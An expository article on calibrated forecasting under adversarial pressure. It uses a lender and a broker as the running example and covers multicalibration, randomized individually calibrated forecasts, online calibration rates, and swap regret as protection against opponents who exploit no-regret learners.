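The correction still helps against a broker who knows which of the lender's 1,000 applicants will default. The lender now approves only people from the safer half, of whom 25 will default. Based on the forecast, the lender expects to gain 0.8 on each of these loans but loses 3, so the total shortfall is 25 × 3.8 = 95, down from 640. But the shortfall per loan has risen, and a broker who can recruit more people who don't intend to repay can cause more than 25 defaults.

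Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) show in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* why the lender cannot solve this by adding groups that depend on the outcome. If the collection includes the group of people who will default, calibration within that group requires a forecast of 100% for all of them. Only a model that predicts every outcome perfectly could satisfy this.

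Wu and colleagues use a more modest version, in which the weights can depend on both characteristics and outcomes, but only in ways that correspond to a specified set of populations. The relationship between characteristics and default can then differ between populations. They show that a model calibrated under all these weights is calibrated in each population, so recalibrating its scores could not improve it in any of them.

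For example, a lender might get half its applicants from branches and half from a website, with half of each group holding a salary account. In the branches, applicants with an account default 10% of the time and those without one 30%. On the website, where brokers have learned to open such accounts for their clients, both default 20% of the time. A model fitted to all the data would give 15% to applicants with an account and 25% to those without, which is wrong in both places. A forecast of 20% for everybody is calibrated in both.

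The lender does this by giving up a characteristic that is useful in the branches, much as Medicare stopped paying more for diabetes with complications. It also needs data from each population, or a good idea of how the populations differ. It can get this data by comparing past years, regions or sales channels, but an adversary may make a change that appears in none of them.

### Selecting on what the model cannot see

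No correction can use a group that the lender cannot identify, such as the first broker's clients, who had taken out a loan in the past week. In Ye and Li's simulations, gender and ethnicity affected the outcome. When Ye and Li withheld these variables from both the models and the corrections, even flexible decision trees barely reduced the bias between groups.

A related characteristic can help only if it is informative enough to change a decision. In the first broker's example, the 600 applicants with a 10% forecast were 100 recent borrowers, who defaulted 30% of the time, and 500 ordinary applicants, who defaulted 6% of the time. Suppose the lender can see who has had a recent credit check, as 80 of the recent borrowers and 120 of the others have. These 200 people default 15.6% of the time, and the remaining 400 default 7.2% of the time.

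Correcting the forecasts on this characteristic leaves them all below the 25% threshold, so the lender approves the same people as before. If the broker sends only recent borrowers, the lender still loses 0.2 on each loan. The shortfall drops from 0.8 to 0.64, but only because the predicted profit is lower.

If just 20 of the ordinary applicants had also undergone a credit check, the default rate among all applicants with a check would be 25.2%. The lender would then refuse that group, and only one in five of the broker's clients would get a loan. Before buying new data, a lender can do this calculation on a sample to see whether the data would move any risky group across the threshold. If no such data exist, the lender can partly randomize its forecasts, which gives some protection even to groups it cannot identify.

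## Randomised forecasts that are calibrated for each individual

In a 2020 paper, Zhao, Ma and Ermon posed the problem of adversaries who exploit miscalibrated predictions. They aimed for forecasts that are calibrated for every individual applicant. Such forecasts would also be calibrated on any set of applicants a broker could put together, even one the lender could not recognise. Nobody can verify that a fixed forecasting rule is calibrated for every individual, so they make the forecasts partly random.

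### Calibration for one applicant

The method forecasts a quantity, such as each applicant's creditworthiness score, as a probability distribution over possible values. The true value falls at some percentile of that distribution. For example, if the forecast gives a 30% chance of a score of 60 or less, a true score of 60 is at the 30th percentile.

Forecasts of this kind are calibrated on average if the percentiles are evenly spread across the population, so that one true score in ten falls in the lowest tenth of its forecast, one in ten in the next tenth, and so on. Individual calibration requires the same even spread for each applicant alone. That spread has to come from chance, either in how the applicant's score turns out or in the forecast itself.

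Zhao, Ma and Ermon measure calibration error as the average distance between the percentiles where true scores land and an even spread. If an applicant's true score always lands at the same percentile, the error is at least 25 percentile points, even if that percentile is the 50th.

### Why no dataset can verify a fixed forecaster

In one hypothetical world, chance decides each applicant's score after they apply. In a second, chance assigned every applicant a fixed score long ago, using the same probabilities. If no two applicants have exactly the same description, the records from the two worlds look alike, so a forecaster passes any given test equally often in both, on average over the possible assignments in the second.

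But in the second world, a fixed forecaster is never individually calibrated. Each applicant has one forecast and one true score, so the true score always falls at the same percentile of the forecast, and the calibration error is at least 25 points for everybody. An adversary who knows the true scores can also split the applicants into those who score above the middle of their forecasts and those who score below it. One group contains at least half the population, and the forecaster errs in the same direction on all of its members.

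Zhao, Ma and Ermon use this argument to prove that no test on a finite dataset can verify individual calibration for a fixed forecaster. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) similarly argues that a tester cannot work out the true individual probabilities to compare with an expert's forecasts, because the data are consistent with many sets of individual probabilities.

Multicalibration avoids the problem by covering only groups that a fairly simple rule can identify. Zhao and Ermon later proposed compensating people for forecast errors as an alternative to individual calibration.

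### How a random number makes a check possible

In the 2020 method, a program draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each applicant, with every value equally likely. The model receives r along with the applicant's data and tries to state a distribution F that satisfies

F(true score) = r,

where F(true score) is the probability that the forecast gives to scores no higher than the true one. If r is 0.1, the true score should be at the 10th percentile of the forecast, so most of the forecast should lie above the truth. If r is 0.9, most of it should lie below. For an applicant with a true score of 60 and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the centre of the forecast should be about 73 when r is 0.1, 60 when r is 0.5 and 47 when r is 0.9.

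Since r is evenly spread for every applicant, the percentiles are too. The draw does not depend on the applicant, so a broker cannot make the percentiles uneven by choosing applicants.

The lender can check this condition without seeing any applicant twice, because each past applicant provides one gap between F(true score) and r. With 10,000 test cases, there is at most a 5% chance that the true share of large gaps exceeds the observed share by more than 1.2 percentage points.

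Small gaps imply individual calibration for most applicants. If only 1% of cases have gaps above 5 percentile points, the theorem implies that at most 9.5% of applicants have a calibration error of 15 points or more. In a group that makes up 20% of the population, at most 5% of cases can then have gaps above 5 points, so the group's calibration error is also limited, to below 10 points, even if the lender has no data that would identify the group. But a group that makes up 1% of the population could consist entirely of cases with large gaps, so the result does not protect groups that small.

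### The cost in sharpness

The model needs a good estimate of an applicant's true score to place that score at the right percentile. It can compensate for a poor estimate by outputting a wider distribution, because a given error then moves the true score by fewer percentiles. With normal distributions, the standard deviation must be about eight times the error to keep the gap below 5 percentile points for every r, so an error of 5 requires a standard deviation of 40.

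Taken to the extreme, this produces a forecaster that is perfectly calibrated but useless. It outputs a distribution so wide that every plausible score is at percentile r. If r is 0.1, it gives a 10% chance that the applicant is below the bank's minimum score, whoever the applicant is. A bank that approves applicants when this chance is 25% or less would approve a random quarter of them.

This forecaster also shows that individual calibration of percentiles does not guarantee calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no event. Among the applicants it gives a 10% chance of being below the minimum, the share actually below it is the same as in the whole population.

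Calibration of percentiles does not penalise forecasts that are too wide, so the user also has to assess their sharpness, meaning how concentrated they are, as *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) points out. Zhao, Ma and Ermon therefore train their model to minimise a mixture of two terms:

(1 − α) × average |F(true score) − r| + α × average of −log(forecast density at the true score).

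The first term rewards calibration. The second is the usual likelihood objective, which rewards forecasts that concentrate probability near the true score. Setting α to 1 gives standard training, and setting it close to 0 makes calibration almost the only goal. The model outputs a normal distribution for each case, and the program draws a new r at every training step.

Rewarding sharpness can also produce forecasts that fail for the most variable cases. In *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, Liu, Cai and Li (2023) give an example in which a known characteristic x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and x. The forecaster must give a limit that 90% of outcomes will stay below. The sharpest limits that achieve 90% coverage overall equal x when x is at most 0.9 and zero when it is higher.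 They cover every case in the first group and none in the second, which is the most variable tenth of the population.

### When the outcome is noisy

A perfect forecaster can fail the check on r. Suppose an applicant's data leave their score uncertain, and the forecaster outputs exactly the right distribution for it. Chance in the outcome then spreads the percentiles evenly, so the forecaster is individually calibrated without any randomness of its own. But those percentiles are unrelated to r, so they differ from it by 33 points on average, compared with zero for the useless forecaster.

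A forecaster that passes the check is therefore individually calibrated, but one that fails may still be well calibrated. When outcomes are very noisy, a model can pass only by forecasting distributions much wider than the noise.

For normal distributions, a model whose estimates have no systematic error is individually calibrated if

stated variance = variance of the outcome + variance of the random shift in the forecast.

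If the outcome has a standard deviation of 10, one forecaster can state a standard deviation of 10 and leave its forecasts unshifted, while another can state 12.5 and shift its forecasts randomly with a standard deviation of 7.5. The second forecaster is less informative, but a hidden error affects its calibration less. If both underestimate an applicant's average score by 5, the first has a calibration error of about 14 percentile points and the second about 11. Reducing the error to 3 points would require a stated standard deviation of about 50, with random shifts almost as large.

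### What the forecasts promise a decision-maker

Zhao, Ma and Ermon also derive limits on how often a decision turns out much worse than predicted. They assume the decision-maker chooses the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast, and that each action's loss only rises or only falls as the true value increases. The actual loss is then at least k times the predicted loss in at most 2/k of cases under average calibration, while under individual calibration the limit is 1/k for each individual.

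For example, under average calibration, losses of at least ten times the predicted amount can occur in up to 20% of cases, and an adversary may be able to find the people among whom such losses are most common. Under individual calibration, the limit is 10% for each person.

A loss can be k times the average loss under the forecast only if the true value falls in the worst 1/k of the forecast distribution. The worst values are the lowest for some actions and the highest for others. Under average calibration, the bound must therefore cover both ends of the distribution, which makes it 2/k.

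The 1/k limit can fail when forecasts are random, because the random draw can determine which action the decision-maker takes. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall by 1, and an investor who buys or sells it loses 1 if the price moves the wrong way and nothing otherwise. Half of the forecaster's draws put the chance of a fall below 25%, so the investor buys, and the other half put the chance of a rise below 25%, so the investor sells. The table shows where the true value can lie in the forecasts.

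| Investor's action | Percentile if the price falls | Percentile if the price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Buys | 0–25 | 25–50 |
| Sells | 50–75 | 75–100 |

Each of the four combinations occurs 25% of the time, so the percentiles can be perfectly even and the forecaster individually calibrated. Yet the investor loses half the time, and each loss is at least four times the predicted average. Under the theorem, losses this large should occur at most 25% of the time. The 1/k limit holds if the harmful values are always at the same end, as they are for a bank that loses money only when it approves people with low scores.

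Two of the three researchers later returned to the problem of predicting losses. In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues found that average calibration does not guarantee accurate predictions of a decision rule's loss. They proposed a form of calibration for decisions that depend on a threshold.

### The crime experiment

Zhao, Ma and Ermon tested whether the method protects groups that nobody listed in advance by training neural networks to predict crime rates in US communities from characteristics such as housing and racial composition. They varied α and measured calibration on the worst-calibrated group containing 20% of the test data. Such a group can be an arbitrary collection of communities, so they also looked for the worst-calibrated group that was easy to describe, such as communities above the median on one characteristic and below it on another.

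Training with more weight on calibration almost always improved calibration in the worst groups and made the forecasts less sharp. Ordinary recalibration, which adjusts the stated percentiles to match their observed frequencies, improved average calibration but did not help the worst groups.

Under standard training, the worst-calibrated describable group was communities with above-median shares of both Black residents and homes with fewer than three bedrooms. Recalibration changed the worst-calibrated group to communities with above-median shares of both immigrants and dense housing, but did not solve the problem. The paper plots the calibration errors without listing their values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

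### The simulated bank

The second experiment tests whether customers who exploit the forecasts cause smaller losses when the forecasts are randomised. The bank has the same payoffs (+1 or −3) and 25% threshold as the lender in the earlier examples, but its payoff depends on whether the customer is qualified, meaning that their score is at or above a minimum.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon used Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset that records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. Their method needs a continuous outcome, and they left its extension to yes-or-no outcomes for future work. They therefore trained a classifier to predict the probability of late payment, added a little random noise to its output, and treated the result as each customer's true creditworthiness.

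Customers in the simulation know their own true scores. A qualified customer gains 0.2 from approval, an unqualified one gains 1, and either loses 0.5 if the bank refuses them. A second neural network, trained on earlier customers' results, uses an applicant's data and true score to predict their expected gain from applying. New customers apply only if the prediction is not negative.

The bank earned less with the randomised forecasts than with standard ones when customers applied at random. But when customers applied only if they expected to gain, the randomised forecasts did much better, and fewer unqualified people applied. Ordinary recalibration made little difference. The paper again shows these results only in plots.

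The synthetic scores favour the method because they depend almost entirely on data that the bank can see, so its model can estimate them well without predicting very wide distributions. Real borrowers may lose their jobs or have debts missing from their files. The experiment is good evidence that randomness can discourage customers from exploiting a model's errors, but it does not show that a real lender would earn more.

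### Can customers still exploit the bank?

Zhao, Ma and Ermon write that with individual calibration "the bank cannot be exploited", whichever customers apply. The condition on r does limit the bank to approving unqualified applicants at most a quarter of the time. An unqualified applicant's true score is below the minimum, so its percentile in the forecast is no higher than the minimum's. The bank approves only if the minimum is at or below the 25th percentile, which for these applicants requires r to be 0.25 or less.

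They describe the result as a limit on the share of approvals that go to unqualified people, but the proof limits the share of applicants who are both unqualified and approved. (The same is true of their 25% limit for average calibration.) If everyone who applies is unqualified, everyone the bank approves is unqualified too. The bank can then lose 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 per application, compared with the 3 it could lose with a fixed model that overrates all of these people.

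The bank is safe only if unqualified people decide not to apply, which depends on how much they lose if refused. In the simulation, an unqualified customer gains 1 if approved and loses 0.5 if refused. One whom the bank approves a quarter of the time would therefore receive 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125 on average, and so does not apply. If they lost 0.1 instead of 0.5 when refused, they would gain 0.175 on average by applying. At this approval rate, the loss from refusal must be at least a third of the gain from approval to deter them.

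The penalty for being refused also deters good customers. Suppose the forecasts are normal distributions that satisfy the condition on r exactly. If a customer's true score is d standard deviations above the minimum, the chance of approval is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d − 0.674.

| Customer's true score | Chance of approval | Bank's average payoff | Customer's average payoff |
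|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the minimum | 91% | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 63% | 0.63 | −0.06 |
| Exactly at the minimum | 25% | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Just below the minimum | 25% | −0.75 | −0.13 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 5% | −0.14 | −0.43 |

No unqualified customers apply, but qualified customers less than about 1.24 standard deviations above the minimum do not apply either. The bank loses the profit it would have made on each of them. Sharper forecasts reduce this loss because fewer customers then fall in that range.

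Like multicalibration, individual calibration alone does not protect the bank from people who know their own outcomes. If a perfect forecaster gives each person in a group a 20% chance of being unqualified, the bank approves everyone in the group who applies, even if only the unqualified people apply. The limit of one approval in four requires the stronger condition that F(true score) is close to r, which is hard to satisfy when outcomes are noisy.

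### Applying again

A refused applicant may apply again. If the bank draws a new r each time, an unqualified applicant with a 25% chance of approval per application has a 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% chance of at least one approval in five tries, which raises the bank's expected loss on this person from 0.75 to about 2.29.

Whether an applicant gains by trying repeatedly depends on when they incur a loss. If they lose 0.5 at every refusal, trying up to five times loses them 0.38 on average. If they lose the 0.5 only when all five tries fail, they gain 0.64. The simulation could not reveal this problem because none of its customers returned.

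Lenders face repeated attempts to pass a rating cut-off even without random forecasts. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications and found that loan officers manipulated ratings when they had incentives to lend more, even though the ratings depended only on hard information. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers found that officers increasingly made several attempts to get a loan over the cut-off, and that additional attempts predicted default. These officers seem to have manipulated the information behind the rating. If each attempt had drawn fresh randomness, they could have resubmitted the same application until it passed.

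Computer-security researchers have reached a similar conclusion about defences for machine-learning models. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues describe a problem that makes randomised defences less secure than their deterministic versions. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible if attackers fully know the system, partly because deterministic defences are easier to evaluate.

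The bank can prevent retries by giving each person one permanent r, which it can compute from a verified identity number and a secret key. But up to a quarter of unqualified people would then have a permanently favourable r, and they would find out when the bank approved them. A broker could send many clients to apply for small loans, see whom the bank approves, and have those clients apply for large ones. So a bank that keeps r fixed also needs to limit how much each person can borrow before it has seen them repay.

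### Fairness to applicants treated by lot

Zhao, Ma and Ermon present individual calibration partly as a way to make predictions fair. A lender may not know which groups need protection, and privacy rules may prevent it from recording who belongs to them. If its forecasts are calibrated for each individual, they don't systematically overstate or understate any group's risk.

However, two applicants with identical data and identical true scores can receive different decisions. In the table above, the bank refuses 37% of qualified applicants whose scores are one standard deviation above the minimum, and any reason it gives them would apply equally to the 63% it approves. The forecaster that approves a random quarter of all applicants is also calibrated for every individual, so a lender can be fair in this sense without favouring creditworthy applicants at all.

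If a fixed model underrates a qualified applicant, it does so every time they apply and at every lender that uses it. If each lender's forecast is drawn independently at random, the applicant may succeed at another lender. Unqualified applicants can also try several lenders, but measures that stop them from retrying also limit qualified applicants.

### Whether randomness is necessary

Liu and colleagues dispute much of the case for randomised forecasts. They first object that the impossibility proof uses a world in which every true value is fixed. In that world, even someone who knows the true distribution has a calibration error of at least 25 percentile points, so the measure is not meaningful there. They argue that the proof therefore does not rule out individual calibration for outcomes that vary continuously.

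Zhao, Ma and Ermon anticipate this in their proof, noting that the argument also works if each true value varies by a tiny amount, since no one can tell from the data how large the variation is. Someone who knew the true distribution would then be perfectly calibrated, but no test could verify that a given fixed forecaster was calibrated. The proof therefore holds as long as the tester makes no assumptions about how the outcomes of similar people are related.

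Liu and colleagues do make such an assumption, namely that people with similar characteristics have similar distributions of outcomes. This excludes the world with fixed scores, where two nearly identical applicants can have unrelated scores. They also show that without such an assumption, an estimate can improve arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate, so the two papers agree more than the dispute suggests.

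Their method does not need randomised forecasts. They train a model on half of the data and calculate its errors on the other half. To forecast for a new applicant, they collect the errors for similar applicants and add the percentiles of those errors to the model's prediction. They prove that the percentiles converge to the true ones.

Calibrating for each individual can require a lot of data. In the worst case, halving the typical error takes about eight times as many cases when applicants differ on one characteristic, and about 4,000 times as many when they differ on ten. A lender can calibrate on fewer characteristics, but unless the omitted ones are unrelated to the errors, the forecasts are calibrated only for groups defined by the characteristics the lender kept. This does not protect against the broker whose clients borrowed last week.

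In tests on eight standard datasets, the method had the lowest average calibration error on six and the lowest worst-group error on six. On one set of medical spending records, reduced to 30 numbers per person, its worst-group error was about 4 percentile points, compared with 8 for the best rival method shown. Worst-group error was estimated from random subsets of the test data, which may miss a group that an adversary would find. The comparison did not include randomised forecasts.

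Liu and colleagues also object that the training objective for randomised forecasts rewards memorisation. If each applicant appears once, a flexible enough network can memorise every true score, place it at exactly percentile r, and make the forecast distribution arbitrarily narrow. Each term of the objective then reaches its best value or improves without limit, although the network has learned nothing about new applicants. Zhao, Ma and Ermon used standard precautions against this, such as stopping training early, and measured calibration on separate test data. They acknowledge that success depends on the model and the data.

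The remaining objection is harder to answer. A forecaster with small gaps is provably individually calibrated for most people, but the only forecaster that the paper proves to have small gaps in every setting is the useless one. A lender has to find out on its own data whether a useful forecaster with small gaps exists, by measuring the gaps and sharpness on held-out cases and comparing its profits with those from a fixed model under both random and selective applications.

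Assuming that similar people have similar outcomes also helps little against an opponent who studies the forecaster and then chooses the outcomes one at a time. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) proves that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee calibration in that setting.

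## Forecasting against an adversary who adapts over many rounds

If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an adversary who chooses the outcomes can predict each forecast and make it wrong. Suppose the adversary controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecast of 30% is then always followed by rain, which makes it 70 percentage points too low, and a forecast of 60% is always followed by a dry day, which makes it 60 points too high. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points, however long the forecaster studies the records.

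Few adversaries have this much control over outcomes, but a broker who decides each day whether to send a lender a good client or a bad one comes close. The forecaster can defend itself by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Here, the randomness keeps the adversary from knowing today's forecast, and the aim is calibration over the whole sequence of rounds, not for each individual.

### How randomising restores calibration

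Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasting a 45% and a 55% chance of rain, and the adversary must decide whether it rains before the toss. It will then rain about equally often after each forecast. If it rains on half of all days, both forecasts are only about 5 points off. If the adversary makes it rain more often, the forecaster can raise both forecasts.

In the 1990s, Foster and Vohra proved that a randomized forecasting method can be calibrated against every adversary. Hart (2023) gives a short proof in *Calibrated Forecasts* and recalls that journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true".

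The proof first assumes that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. This strategy may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far, but it implies a probability of rain each day. The forecaster states that probability, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. With N = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, so rounding adds an error of at most 5 percentage points, or 1/(2N) in general.

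Chance adds a further error, because on n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days typically differs from the expected number by at most √n / 2. Over T days, the sum of these differences is largest when the forecaster uses all N values equally often. The total is N × √(T/N) / 2 = √(NT) / 2, which is √(N/T) / 2 per day. If T is at least N³, this is no more than 1/(2N). Together, rounding and chance produce an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 1/N.

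The last step drops the assumption that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. It uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games with finitely many strategies in which players can choose at random. If a player who knows the opponent's strategy can always achieve a certain score, then some random strategy achieves that score on average against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who knows the opponent's strategy can always at least break even, and picking each move a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. Forecasting on a grid for a fixed number of days is also a finite game, so some random method of forecasting keeps the expected error at or below 1/N against every adversary. A bound of 10 percentage points takes 1,000 days, and a bound of 1 point takes a million.

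This argument proves that the method exists without saying what it is, but other researchers have since constructed such methods explicitly.

### What the adversary must not see

The adversary can know the forecaster's method, all past forecasts and outcomes, and the probability of each forecast the forecaster might randomly draw today. But they must choose the outcome without seeing which forecast was drawn, or they could again make it rain exactly when the forecast is low.

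A lender can meet this condition when a broker chooses which client to send before the model produces a score. It is harder to meet when the outcome comes after the forecast, because an approved borrower knows the forecast was below the lender's threshold and can still decide not to repay.

A forecaster who doesn't randomise can achieve only weaker guarantees. One is continuous calibration, discussed in *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026), which in effect pools nearby forecasts. This can fail to protect someone who acts on a threshold. Suppose the adversary makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, and the forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50%. It would rain on half of all days, so the pooled forecasts would look almost perfectly calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% would carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy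 one.

### How fast the error can shrink

Researchers usually state the rates for the total error over T rounds, which is T times the ECE. Hart's proof gives a total that grows like T^(2/3). The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Total over T rounds | Increase in rounds needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, Foster and Vohra's rate | T^(2/3) | 8 times |
| ECE, best explicit rate | T^0.663 | 7.8 times |
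| ECE, limit that no method can beat | T^0.544 | 4.6 times |
| Calibration Decision Loss | T^0.5 | 4 times |

The rate of T^(2/3) went unimproved for more than two decades. A 2025 proof showed that some improvement was possible but did not specify how much. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson obtained the exponent 0.663 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Their proof, like Hart's, does not provide a practical algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a computationally efficient algorithm that also improves on T^(2/3), by an unspecified margin.

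These improvements come from using new errors to cancel old ones. Suppose it has rained on 35% of the days with a 30% forecast, and the chance of rain tomorrow is 25%. If the forecaster states 30% again, the small error this introduces is in the opposite direction and offsets part of the earlier one. Dai and Fishelson analyse this as a board game in which one player tries to leave as many uncancelled errors on the board as possible and the other tries to remove them.

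*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) notes that the lower limit of T^0.544 applies even to an adversary who ignores the forecasts. An adversary can therefore keep the error from shrinking quickly without reacting to the forecaster.

Decision-makers' losses can shrink faster than the ECE, because many calibration errors never change a decision. Hu and Wu constructed a forecaster whose Calibration Decision Loss falls roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, which is faster than any method can reduce the ECE. Calibration Decision Loss is the largest average loss from trusting the forecasts in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1.

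Reducing the squared calibration error limits decision losses only indirectly. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) reduces the total squared error over T rounds to about T^(1/3), an average of T^(−2/3) per round. Foster and Hart show that the loss in any bounded decision is at most a constant multiple of the square root of this average. The bound on the loss therefore shrinks only as T^(−1/3), so halving the loss could again take eight times as many rounds.

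All these rates are for events with two possible outcomes. With many possible outcomes, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially as the target error shrinks, according to *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026).

### From calibrated forecasts to low swap regret

Calibrated forecasts also limit what an opponent can earn over many rounds. For example, a broker might send a lender one applicant per round. Good applicants repay and bad ones default, but the lender has to decide whether to lend without knowing which type the broker sent. The broker earns more from bad applicants because they pay higher fees.

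| | Lender approves | Lender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Broker sends a good applicant | Broker 0.2, lender 1 | Both 0 |
| Broker sends a bad applicant | Broker 1, lender −3 | Both 0 |

Suppose the lender's model gives 600 of 1,000 applicants a 10% risk of default and the other 400 a 40% risk. The lender's threshold is 25%, so it approves the 600. In fact, 30% of the 600 would default, and only 10% of the 400 would. The lender loses an average of 0.2 on each approval, or 120 in total.

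Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what they would have earned by taking the best single action in every round. Approving everybody would have earned the lender 120. The lender's regret is 240, because the 400 refused applicants would have brought in 0.6 each.

Swap regret is the most a player could have gained by switching each action to a single alternative every time it was used. The lender could have gained 120 by refusing the applicants it approved and 240 by approving those it refused, so its swap regret is 360.

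If the forecasts had been calibrated, the swap regret would have been zero, because swapping one action for another is a different rule that uses only the forecast, and no such rule beats best responding to a calibrated one. The earliest algorithms for achieving low swap regret best responded to calibrated forecasts, according to *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025).

When calibration is imperfect, the lender's average swap regret is at most its stake (4) multiplied by the ECE. The same limit applies to the cost of wrong decisions.

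### The most an opponent can earn

The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by committing to a fixed strategy to which the other responds optimally. If the broker commits to sending a share q of bad applicants, the lender earns 1 − 4q on each approval and will approve as long as q is no more than 25%. The broker earns 0.2 × (1 − q) + q = 0.2 + 0.8q per approval, so its best choice is q = 25%, which earns it 0.4. (At exactly 25% the lender is indifferent, and the definition assumes that it then does what the broker prefers.)

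Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that if a player's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the opponent's average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value, however the opponent varies its play. They prove this by grouping the rounds by the player's action and analyzing each group separately.

When the lender refuses, the broker earns nothing. Let q be the share of bad applicants among those the lender approves. If q is at most 25%, approval was a best response to that mix, so the broker earns at most 0.4 on average in these rounds. If q is higher, the broker earns more than 0.4 by

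0.8 × (q − 0.25) = 0.2 × (4q − 1).

But 4q − 1 is what the lender could have gained per approval by refusing these applicants, so it counts towards the lender's swap regret. The broker's average payoff over all rounds is therefore at most

0.4 + 0.2 × the lender's average swap regret.

This argument does not depend on the order in which the broker sends the applicants, so the broker cannot gain by choosing that order. The same steps work in any finite game, with a different constant in place of 0.2.

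Since the lender's swap regret is at most four times its ECE, the broker earns at most 0.4 + 0.8 × ECE per round. With a forecaster that achieves Hart's guarantee, this limit is 0.48 after 1,000 rounds and 0.408 after a million. However, the forecaster must learn which type the broker sent in every round, even when the lender refused.

### How an opponent exploits an ordinary learner

Many learning algorithms, known as no-regret algorithms, guarantee only that their ordinary regret becomes small relative to the number of rounds. Deng and colleagues give a game in which an opponent can earn far more than the Stackelberg value against many of these algorithms. Each cell in this version of the game shows the opponent's payoff followed by the learner's.

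| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most zero on average against Left or Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

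Suppose the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Totals at the end for Left, Middle and Right | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 | 0 |

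During the first 500 rounds, Middle builds up such a poor record that it takes the entire second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right for 450 rounds, although Middle would have earned 1 in each of them. The opponent earns an average of 0.9 per round instead of zero.

The learner's ordinary regret does not reveal the problem, because the learner earned zero in total and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle every time it played Right.

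This learner is in effect a decision-maker who trusts badly calibrated forecasts. Its forecast is the share of past rounds in which the opponent played Top, and it plays the best response to that forecast. From round 551 to the end, the forecast falls from 91% to 50%, while the opponent never plays Top.

In practice, no-regret algorithms switch actions gradually and somewhat randomly, since a learner that always plays the current leader can do very badly in other games. But several of the most popular ones, including multiplicative weights, almost always choose actions whose totals are close to the highest. Deng and colleagues prove that the same trick works against every algorithm with this property.

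### Keeping a separate record for each action

A learner with low swap regret escapes exploitation because it judges each action only on the rounds in which it played that action. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that once this learner switches to Right, it starts a new record for Right, in which Middle immediately looks better. The learner then moves to Middle, and the opponent begins to lose 2 per round.

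Blum and Mansour showed how to build such a learner from ordinary ones without forecasting. The algorithm runs one no-regret learner for each action. In every round, each learner recommends odds for all the actions, and the algorithm picks one learner at random and follows its recommendation. It sets the odds of picking each learner so that the chance of picking the learner for Right equals the overall chance of playing Right, and likewise for the other actions. The algorithm then scales each learner's feedback by the probability of playing its action. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a version of this method has an average swap regret of at most about 0.036 after 10,000 rounds.

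Deng and colleagues prove that ordinary no-regret learning limits the opponent to the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions, because the learner's swap regret is then small too. The same limit holds in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A lender that only approves or refuses loans may therefore be safe with a simple no-regret algorithm that becomes exploitable when the lender adds a third option, such as a smaller loan.

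### Why high swap regret can always be exploited

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves the converse. If a learner's swap regret can reach R, there is a game in which an opponent who knows the algorithm earns R/2 more in total than by getting the Stackelberg value every round.

They build the game from the learner's mistakes, which in the example meant playing Right instead of Middle. The new game keeps the learner's payoffs but changes the opponent's. When the learner plays Right, the opponent gets half of what the learner would have gained by switching to Middle, so the opponent earns 0.5 with Bottom and loses 0.5 with Top. When the learner plays anything else, the opponent earns zero.

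The learner's payoffs are unchanged, so the same 1,000 moves by the opponent produce the same responses. The opponent earns 450 × 0.5 = 225, half the swap regret. The opponent could not earn more than zero with a fixed strategy, because a learner who best responded to it would play Right only if Middle were no better.

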